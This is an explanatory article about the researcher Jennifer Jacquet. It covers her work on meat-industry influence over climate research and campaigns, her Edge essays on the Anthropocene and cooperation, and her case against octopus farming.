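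The CLEAR Center has received or been promised at least $3.7 million, including $2.88 million from the non-profit arm of the animal feed industry's trade association. In an internal document, that donor described Mitloehner as "a neutral, credible, third-party voice". AgNext's total is higher, at $4.4 million including pending grants, but roughly two-fifths of it comes from outside the industry, through a federal grant, a state appropriation and a conservation foundation.

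Morris and Jacquet scored both academics on another set of 20 yes-or-no questions. Mitloehner scored 19 and Stackhouse-Lawson 15. Four of the questions correspond to the tactics in *The Playbook*:

| Is there public evidence that the academic... | Mitloehner | Stackhouse-Lawson |
|---|---|---|
| denied or played down the problem? | No | No |
| denied or played down the industry's part in it? | Yes | Yes |
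| attacked critics personally? | Yes | No |
| opposed regulation or promoted policies that suit the industry? | Yes | Yes |

Neither academic denies climate change, so this case begins at the second tactic. The evidence of personal attacks includes posts in which Mitloehner called Marco Springmann, a co-author of the EAT-Lancet report, an "activist vegan" and "very junior". The report recommended that people eat much less meat.

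Morris and Jacquet warn that a high score "is not conclusive". Several questions count things academics ordinarily do, such as testifying to lawmakers, and one asks whether industry groups have cited the person's work, which the person can't control. The researchers scored no comparison group, so a reader can't tell how, for example, an academic with close ties to solar companies would have scored. The details of the money and the missing disclosures are stronger evidence than the total scores.

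The nutrition scholar Marion Nestle (2024), in *How the food industry exerts influence II*, raised a different concern, about the paper's focus on two individuals. She considers industry influence a systemic problem and has mostly stopped naming the people who write industry-funded studies. Jacquet herself advised aiming at institutions in *Is Shame Necessary?*. The paper does cover the two centres and their donors, but most of its detail is about Mitloehner.

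### Is Mitloehner wrong about cows?

Mitloehner has publicly defended his position. He told Ireland's parliament in 2022 that if Irish farmers cut their herds, production would probably move to less efficient farms elsewhere and emissions could rise. This is a serious objection to limits on farming in one country, but it doesn't apply to campaigns to eat less meat, because it assumes that demand stays the same. He has also argued that giving up meat achieves little compared with cutting fossil fuels.

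The more technical dispute is about how to count methane. The usual measure, GWP100, counts each tonne of methane as about 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the amount that would have a similar effect over a century. But most methane breaks down within a decade or so, so a herd of constant size roughly replaces the methane that is disappearing and adds little further warming. A newer measure, GWP*, allows for this by comparing current emissions with those of 20 years ago. In one common version, it multiplies today's methane emissions by 128 and subtracts 120 times the emissions of 20 years ago.

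| Herd | Methane 20 years ago (tonnes a year) | Methane now (tonnes a year) | GWP100 result (tonnes of CO2 equivalent) | GWP* result (tonnes of CO2 equivalent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large and steady | 100 | 100 | 2,800 | 800 |
| Large and shrinking | 100 | 90 | 2,520 | −480 |
| Small and new | 0 | 10 | 280 | 1,280 |

The shrinking herd emits nine times as much methane as the new one, yet it counts as cooling the planet under GWP*. Mitloehner has used the measure to argue that American beef and dairy could become climate neutral before 2050 without smaller herds. The NCBA has lobbied federal officials to adopt it, according to DeSmog's *National Cattlemen's Beef Association (NCBA)*.

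GWP* is a legitimate measure, and for the world as a whole it predicts temperature better than the older measure. Scientists disagree about using it for a single country or industry. Used that way, it treats a large herd's past emissions as an allowance and penalises poorer countries whose herds are still growing.

The evidence that Mitloehner's work changed policy is mixed. The feed industry's trade association credited one of his reports with keeping advice to eat less meat out of the US dietary guidelines for 2015 to 2020, but lobbyists have a reason to exaggerate their successes to the members who pay them. The association also used the report to support a ban on "Meatless Mondays" in the armed forces, which passed the House but was not included in the Senate's bill. A clearer, though small, effect came in 2019, when the office of Congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez removed a reference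 to cows from a fact sheet after speaking to Mitloehner.

### Campaigns against eating less meat

Jacquet's early work on seafood led her to doubt campaigns aimed at shoppers, but she is more hopeful about campaigns on meat. Loy and Jacquet (2025), in *The animal agriculture industry’s obstruction of campaigns promoting individual climate action*, argue that eating less meat could cut emissions significantly and that people can start at once. Even if the world stopped using fossil fuels immediately, emissions from food would push warming past 1.5°C between 2051 and 2063, according to Lauber (2025), in *The Animal Agriculture Industry’s Role in Obstructing Climate Action*, a chapter in a book Jacquet co-edited.

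Loy and Jacquet traced a series of campaigns and the industry's reactions through public material from 1989 to 2023. In 1989 the Greenhouse Crisis Foundation, an environmental group, made eating less meat the fourth of 101 steps against global warming. The National Cattlemen's Association, which became the NCBA in 1996, paid a researcher at Texas A&M University to estimate the industry's emissions, and he concluded that cattle were not a significant source. The lead author of a government report on livestock methane called his estimate "rather low".

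The association spent $25,000 the next year on research to rebut *Diet for a New America*, a campaign and book that linked meat to global warming. It spent another $100,000 on newspaper advertisements after activists handed out vegetarian leaflets on Earth Day. In 1992 the Beyond Beef campaign asked people to eat half as much meat, and 13 industry groups formed the Food Facts Coalition to oppose it. The industry also hired two large public relations firms, which offered journalists free trips to ranches in Wyoming.

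Later campaigns met similar resistance. Baltimore's schools adopted Meatless Monday in 2009, and industry lobbyists sent them "cease and desist" letters. In 2012 an internal newsletter at the US Department of Agriculture suggested a meatless day in the department's canteens. The department withdrew the newsletter under pressure from the NCBA, which called Meatless Monday an "animal rights extremist campaign".

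Oil companies have taken the opposite approach to personal responsibility. BP gave consumers a carbon footprint calculator in 2004, and Chevron's advertisements showed people promising to unplug things. Loy and Jacquet conclude that an industry's attitude depends on the context and the particular action. They note that oil companies promoted steps with little effect, such as turning off lights, rather than bigger ones, such as installing solar panels. Sales may be part of the reason, since turning off a few lights barely reduces an oil company's sales, whereas eating half as much beef halves the amount a person buys. The meat industry's resistance suggests that it feared the campaigns would work, but they might have failed anyway.

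One of the paper's comparisons is questionable. Loy and Jacquet report that Mitloehner estimated in 2016 that a meatless day each week would cut US emissions by 0.3 per cent, compared with 0.7 to 1.4 per cent in peer-reviewed studies. Morris and Jacquet give his figure as 0.6 per cent, apparently from the same report. If 0.6 per cent is correct, his estimate was only slightly below the published range.

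Nobody has measured how much the industry's efforts changed what people think or eat. As indirect evidence, Sentient Media cites a 2023 poll of 1,404 American adults, in which 74 per cent thought giving up meat would have little or no effect on climate change. They may have reached that view without the industry's help. Researchers have also estimated that Americans could have avoided up to 13 billion tonnes of emissions by halving their beef consumption from 1992, according to The Daily Climate's *Beef industry worked to downplay its climate impact for decades*. That is a little less than two years of the world's livestock emissions by the FAO's 2006 estimate. The figure assumes that the campaign to halve consumption would have succeeded completely, so the industry's opposition cannot have prevented nearly that much.

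### The cattlemen's archive

Because public statements can't show what an industry thought in private, Jacquet and Loy went to the National Cattlemen's Association's archives and found a 17-page internal memo from 1989 called "Strategic Plan on the Environment". The association wrote it after one of its representatives attended a government workshop on reducing emissions, according to a Vox article quoted in Vancouver Humane Society's *A newly surfaced document reveals the beef industry’s secret climate plan*. Jacquet and her colleagues published the finding in 2025. They noted that other meat and dairy representatives had also attended the workshop, according to Inside Climate News' *The American Beef Industry Understood Its Climate Impact Decades Ago*.

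The researchers compare this with Exxon, but Exxon's own scientists had modelled global warming privately, while the cattlemen learned about methane at a workshop run by the Environmental Protection Agency. The memo shows that the association knew about the issue 17 years before the FAO's report, but not that it knew anything the government didn't.

A University of Miami press release of 7 October 2026, *Study documents beef industry group's early efforts to counter climate concerns* (Udel, 2026), announced a broader study of the association's response. The paper, *Global warming and the National Cattlemen's Association 1986–1996* (Loy, 2026), combines archival documents with scientific studies, media interviews and government reports. In *Big Beef against climate science* (Ilanko, 2026), the public health researcher John Kerr noted that the records existed only on paper and that the researchers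 searched the boxes by hand.

Earlier research on trade associations had concentrated on lobbying, but Loy found that the cattlemen relied mainly on communications. They gathered information about campaign groups, paid academics to produce statistics that presented the science differently, and tried to influence politicians and the public. They also questioned global warming itself, which is the first tactic in *The Playbook* and one that Mitloehner and Stackhouse-Lawson did not use. Scientists had suggested ways to reduce methane from cattle, but Loy found no evidence that the association researched or promoted any of them. She concludes that it treated global warming as a threat to demand for beef.

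Internal plans are better evidence of intent than advertisements, because they record what an organisation wanted to achieve. But they show the aims of the association's staff and leaders, and individual ranchers may have thought differently. The absence of research on methane is harder to interpret, because files can go missing and companies or universities may have done such work without the association. The documents can't show whether the campaign delayed regulation, since the government might have left cattle alone anyway.

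Kerr thought that farming lobbies in New Zealand had used many of the same tactics, perhaps to a lesser extent. He added that these groups now generally accept that agricultural methane contributes to climate change, and that they have a legitimate part in deciding what to do about it.

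## What has she argued about the Anthropocene and the treatment of animals?

Jacquet argues that humans have become a main force changing the planet, but that people should not conclude the damage is inevitable. She set out much of this view in short answers for the website Edge between 2011 and 2018. Her work on octopus farming fits this view. In 2019 she and three colleagues asked governments, companies and universities to stop investing in the industry while it barely existed.

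### Six answers for Edge

The literary agent John Brockman took his discussion group, the Reality Club, online as Edge in 1996. Each year he chose a question with three old members, including George Dyson, and emailed it to scientists, writers and artists. Edge's *How Is the Internet Changing the Way You Think?* (2010) describes how he edited the replies and posted them without reader comments. The replies are closer to opinion essays than to research papers. In the Long Now Foundation's *Edge Question 02018* (2018), Brockman explained that he stopped in 2018 because he had run out of questions after twenty years.

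Jacquet contributed to six rounds of Edge's question series. Three of her answers promote a term: *Keystone Consumer* (2011), *The Anthropocebo Effect* (2013) and *The Anthropocene* (2017). Two more appear in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) and Edge's *What Do You Consider the Most Interesting Recent [Scientific] News?* (2016). For the last round, contributors sent in their own questions, and Edge (2018) published hers.

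| Year | Title or subject | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Keystone Consumer | A small group of buyers can ruin a resource or wipe out a species. |
| 2012 | Tit For Tat | Cooperation can evolve among selfish individuals. |
| 2013 | The Anthropocebo Effect | Calling humans the dominant cause of environmental change may make the damage worse. |
| 2016 | Responsibility for climate change | Blame has moved from countries to consumers to the companies that produce fossil fuels. |
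| 2017 | The Anthropocene | Humans are a planetary force, whatever geologists decide to call the period. |
| 2018 | Her "last question" | She asked which systems could prevent widespread denial of scientific knowledge. |

She did not contribute to Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014) or *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015).

### A new name for the present

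Geologists call the period since the last ice age the Holocene. It began 11,700 years ago, when the climate warmed enough for people to take up farming. In her 2017 answer, Jacquet argued that the name no longer fits a planet with 400 parts per million of carbon dioxide in its air and traces of nuclear explosions in its rocks. She also gave the example of Oklahoma, which had 907 earthquakes in 2015. Oil and gas companies caused nearly all of them by pumping salty waste water into the rock.

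The Anthropocene Working Group, a panel of 35 people, most of them scientists, voted in 2016 to formally propose the new epoch. It favoured a mid-twentieth-century start, whereas Jacquet had written in 2013 that the period began around 1800. Two geologists objected that the new layer was only a few centimetres of sediment, which is hard to tell apart from the Holocene beneath it. They thought the Anthropocene was more a prediction about future rocks than a description of present ones. In March 2024 the responsible geological subcommission voted the proposal down, and the International Union of Geological Sciences upheld the vote.

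Jacquet had already discounted that outcome, writing that enough of society had decided the Anthropocene was here and that the more interesting question was whether humans are prepared for "this kind of control". Control is too strong a word for her example, since the oil companies did not mean to cause earthquakes. But Oklahoma shows that people can reverse some of their effects. The state restricted waste-water injection, low oil prices slowed drilling, and the number of earthquakes large enough to feel fell by about two-thirds within two years.

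### The anthropocebo effect

Four years earlier, Jacquet had worried that the idea of the Anthropocene would make people who believed it more pessimistic. Her letter *The anthropocebo effect* (2013), published in *Conservation Biology* that October, drew on two effects known in medicine. In the placebo effect, a patient who expects a pill to help feels better, although the pill contains nothing active. In the nocebo effect, a patient who hears about side effects becomes more likely to have them. Jacquet proposed that people who hear that humans dominate the planet's changes similarly fall into "a certain pessimism that makes us accept human destruction as inevitable", which makes the destruction worse.

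The analogy with the nocebo effect is useful up to a point. People who expect a symptom can develop it themselves as a result, but one person's pessimism has no measurable effect on the climate. Jacquet's effect matters only if many people, or a few powerful ones, abandon action they would otherwise have taken. That makes it more like a public goods game in which players stop giving because they expect everyone else to stop.

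In her Edge answer, Jacquet gave no data to show that blaming humanity as a whole for environmental damage makes people fatalistic, but researchers could test this. They could show three groups the same facts about extinction and warming, since bad news may depress people whatever explanation comes with it. One group would read that humanity as a whole is the cause, another that particular industries and policies are, and the third would get no explanation. The researchers would then ask how inevitable each group thinks the damage is and, some weeks later, whether its members had given money or time to prevent it. If Jacquet is right, the first group will be the most fatalistic and do the least, and the fatalism will account for the difference.

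The closest large experiment had mixed results. In 2024 the psychologist Madalina Vlasceanu and an international team reported testing 11 ways of communicating about climate change on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Gloomy messages made people more willing to share climate information on social media, but also made them do less of a tedious online task that paid for planting trees. Jacquet would expect only the second result, though the experiment tested frightening news in general rather than the claim that humans dominate the Earth.

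In 2017 Edge asked which scientific idea more people should know, and Jacquet chose the Anthropocene. This later answer is also hard to reconcile with a strong anthropocebo effect, because spreading the idea would do harm if it made people give up. By then she was stressing that it gives people a sense of responsibility as well as power. People could plausibly respond by giving up or by feeling responsible, and which reaction is more common probably depends on whether they hear about anything they can do.

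Jacquet returned to the emotional side of the subject in a July 2016 essay for *Lapham's Quarterly*, *Human Error (Survivor Guilt in the Anthropocene)*. In a talk for Edge, *Jennifer Jacquet on Extinction*, she called "conspicuous extinction" a strange predicament of the twenty-first century. The phrase contrasts with Pauly's shifting baselines, in which losses go unnoticed, because people watch a conspicuous extinction as it happens.

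### Does human nature stand in the way?

In *Challenging the Idea That Humans Are Not Designed to Solve Climate Change* (2021), Jacquet and the psychologist Quentin Atkinson disputed a scientific-sounding version of the pessimism she worried about. According to this view, evolution shaped human minds to deal with immediate dangers such as predators, so people can't respond properly to a threat as slow and distant as climate change.

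The argument's main weakness is that human nature is much the same everywhere, but responses to climate change differ. Britain has roughly halved its territorial emissions since 1990, while many other countries' emissions have risen. Jacquet's climate game showed a similar difference on a small scale when the rules changed but human nature did not. Most groups reached the target when the bonus came the next day, but none did when it paid for planting trees.

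Psychology is still relevant. The tree-planting groups did fail, and some of Britain's fall came from factories moving abroad. A fair reading is that human psychology makes the problem harder but not insoluble, so it is no reason to give up.

Jacquet's 2012 answer, which provides some background for her optimism, concerns the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 point each if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A player always scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two rational players end up with 1 point each when they could have had 3.

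Repeating the game changes this. The political scientist Robert Axelrod asked experts for strategies and ran the strategies against each other on a computer. The winner was Tit For Tat, which cooperates on the first move and then copies whatever the other player did last. Over ten rounds with the points above, two Tit For Tat players earn 30 each, while two constant defectors earn 10 each. A constant defector beats Tit For Tat by 14 to 9, but would have done much better by cooperating.

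Jacquet's favourite demonstration was an experiment in which Manfred Milinski, later her co-author, put a single stickleback in a tank with a predator nearby and a mirror along the side. A parallel mirror made the fish seem to have a companion that kept pace with it, while a mirror set at an angle of 32 degrees made the companion seem to fall behind. The sticklebacks were twice as likely to enter the half of the tank nearest the predator when the companion seemed to keep up. According to Edge, Jacquet concluded that this was the first proof that cooperation based on reciprocity had evolved among egoists, "albeit small ones".

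That claims more than the experiment shows. Sticklebacks like to stay close together, so a fish might hang back simply because its companion has, without tracking what the companion did before. Tit For Tat also suits pairs much better than large groups, since a country that raises its emissions to punish one polluter also harms every country that kept its word.

### Which humans?

Words like "humans" and "Anthropocene" also spread the blame evenly, which Jacquet argued against in two of her Edge answers. In 2011 she borrowed an idea from the biologist Bob Paine, who removed the starfish from a stretch of seashore and watched mussels crowd out nearly everything else. A species with such a large effect relative to its numbers is called a keystone species. By analogy, Jacquet used "keystone consumers" for groups of people whose demand structures the market for a resource. Her examples include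 wealthy Chinese diners who want shark fin soup and customers of expensive restaurants that serve orange roughy.

The practical advice is to find those buyers first. Farms use 80 per cent of the water consumed in the United States, so Jacquet asked why so many conservation campaigns focus on households. She made the same point about Santa Fe in her essay on shame that year.

Some of her claims need correcting. She wrote that one in four mammals is threatened with extinction, "1,141 of the 5,487", but those figures come to about one in five. The share is one in four only if one excludes species that scientists know too little about to assess. She listed the great auk, a seabird, among extinct mammals. She also wrote that the 15 per cent of people who live in rich regions consume 32 times as much as the other 85 per cent. The geographer Jared Diamond had published that ratio in 2008 as an average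 per person, which would make the rich regions' total between five and six times everyone else's. That 15 per cent was also about a billion people, which is hard to describe as a small group.

The concept works best where other buyers would not step in. If only a few collectors want a rare orchid, persuading them to stop buying it saves the orchid. But if some people stop buying a fish that many others would eat at a lower price, fishing may continue. Jacquet had encountered this problem in her early work on seafood.

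By 2016 she had moved her attention from buyers to sellers. She wrote that scientists and journalists first compared countries' emissions, then turned to individual consumers in the 2000s, at least in the United States. She attributed this partly to psychologists, who study individuals and were among the first social scientists to get headlines for climate research. Historians and sociologists then documented how fossil fuel companies had misled the public. She also wrote on Edge that the failure of researchers and journalists to notice this sooner was "their (our) biggest failure on climate action". She thought blame mattered because people expect whoever caused a problem to help fix it.

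### The case against octopus farming

Octopus is a fairly expensive food, and most of it is caught in the wild by fishing boats, which land more than 300,000 tonnes a year. Companies and government laboratories in several countries have spent decades trying to farm octopuses, but no large industry exists, mainly because the young are very hard to keep alive. Jacquet wrote *The Case Against Octopus Farming* (2019) for the American policy magazine *Issues in Science and Technology* with Becca Franks, who studies animal welfare, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith and the animal behaviour researcher Walter Sánchez-Suárez.

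They begin with feed. Octopuses are carnivores, and a farmed one eats about three times its own weight in food over its life. A farm producing 3,000 tonnes a year would need some 9,000 tonnes of feed, much of it made from wild fish and shellfish. Farming a predator this way can add to the pressure on the sea that supporters of farming promise to relieve.

Would-be octopus farmers dispute this. The Spanish seafood company Nueva Pescanova, which has planned a large octopus farm in the Canary Islands, told the BBC in 2023 that its feed would use waste and by-products from fish already caught. It also says farming would take pressure off wild octopuses. Using by-products would answer much of the objection if the company could keep doing so at full scale, but other fish farms already buy them, and a new buyer may push those farms towards whole fish. Farming would take pressure off wild octopuses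 only to the extent that diners ate farmed octopus instead of wild. If a farm sold 3,000 tonnes and the wild catch fell by only 1,000, people would eat 2,000 tonnes more octopus, and the farm would still need feed.

Jacquet and her three colleagues write that octopuses explore, solve problems and can tell individual people apart. Most species live alone, and crowded animals may attack or eat each other. The group argues that a farm would have to keep octopuses in bare, controlled surroundings with almost nothing to do, and that such a life suits them particularly badly.

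Intelligence alone doesn't prove that an animal suffers, so the argument also needs evidence that octopuses can feel pain. The best summary of that evidence is a later review from outside the group, which the philosopher Jonathan Birch and colleagues wrote for the British government in 2021. They reviewed about 300 studies and found very strong evidence that octopuses are sentient. They were also convinced that high-welfare octopus farming is impossible. The next year Parliament included octopuses, squid and cuttlefish in the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act, although the act does not ban farming them.

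Nueva Pescanova has replied that it handles its animals properly and has seen no cannibalism in its tanks. Some wild octopuses do tolerate neighbours. Godfrey-Smith has studied a site in Jervis Bay, Australia, where a dozen or more live close together, but they fight a good deal and, unlike octopuses in a tank, they can leave. Preventing cannibalism would solve one problem, but it would not show that the animals were well.

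The last part of the case against octopus farming is that nobody needs the product. Octopus sells mainly to well-off customers who have plenty else to eat, so a ban would not leave anyone hungry. In Jacquet's earlier terms, these customers are keystone consumers. Their lack of need doesn't justify a ban on its own, since most luxuries are legal, but it removes what is usually the strongest defence of farming animals, that people must eat. An investor could still point to jobs, and the argument would be weaker against a cheap farmed fish that poor families depend on.

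Timing strengthens the case, because an industry is far easier to stop before it opens. Closing an established one puts people out of work and provokes the kind of lobbying that Jacquet has documented by the beef industry.

### What researchers know about farmed sea animals

In *Animal welfare risks of global aquaculture*, Franks, Ewell and Jacquet (2021) estimated that farms produced between 250 and 408 billion aquatic animals in 2018, including 59 to 129 billion fish and other vertebrates. The animals weighed 82 million tonnes in total and came from at least 408 species, about 20 times the number of species farmed on land.

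The ranges are wide because governments report sea animals by weight. A tonne of 5-kilogram salmon is 200 animals, while a tonne of 20-gram shrimp is 50,000. A small error in the assumed size of a small animal changes the total by billions.

Franks, Ewell and Jacquet searched for publications on the welfare of each species. They found specialised information for only 84 species, or about a fifth. Those species made up 30 per cent of the individual animals. The other 70 per cent belonged to species with no welfare publications, or to groups that the official statistics don't identify by species.

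In "Animal welfare risks of global aquaculture", Jacquet and her co-authors treated a lack of knowledge about a species' welfare as a sign of extreme risk. They reasoned that a farmer can't meet needs that nobody has studied. This is a sensible rule for deciding what to research, but it doesn't measure suffering. Some unstudied animals may do reasonably well on farms, while millions of salmon die in their cages every year despite a large literature on their welfare.

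### Bans and farm plans

American states with no commercial octopus farms passed the first bans on octopus farming. Washington passed its ban in March 2024. California followed in September with a law that also forbids the sale of farmed octopus, including imports. In July 2024, two US senators, a Democrat and a Republican, introduced the OCTOPUS Act, which would have banned octopus farming and imports of farmed octopus nationally. That Congress ended in January 2025 without passing it.

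Nueva Pescanova's proposed farm in the port of Las Palmas, on Gran Canaria, is the best-known test of whether the industry will start. It would produce about 3,000 tonnes a year, or roughly a million animals. By 2024 the regional government had asked for a fuller environmental assessment before deciding. The American bans could not stop the farm from opening, but California's would prevent it from selling there.

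Jacquet's part in this is easiest to document at the national level. In August 2024 she led a group of researchers who published a letter in *Science* supporting the OCTOPUS Act. In her biography, she mentions "numerous efforts in favor of stronger protections for octopuses" but doesn't name them. The 2019 article gave campaigners a scientific case several years before the first state acted, so it could plausibly have influenced the state laws, but animal welfare groups were also lobbying for them.
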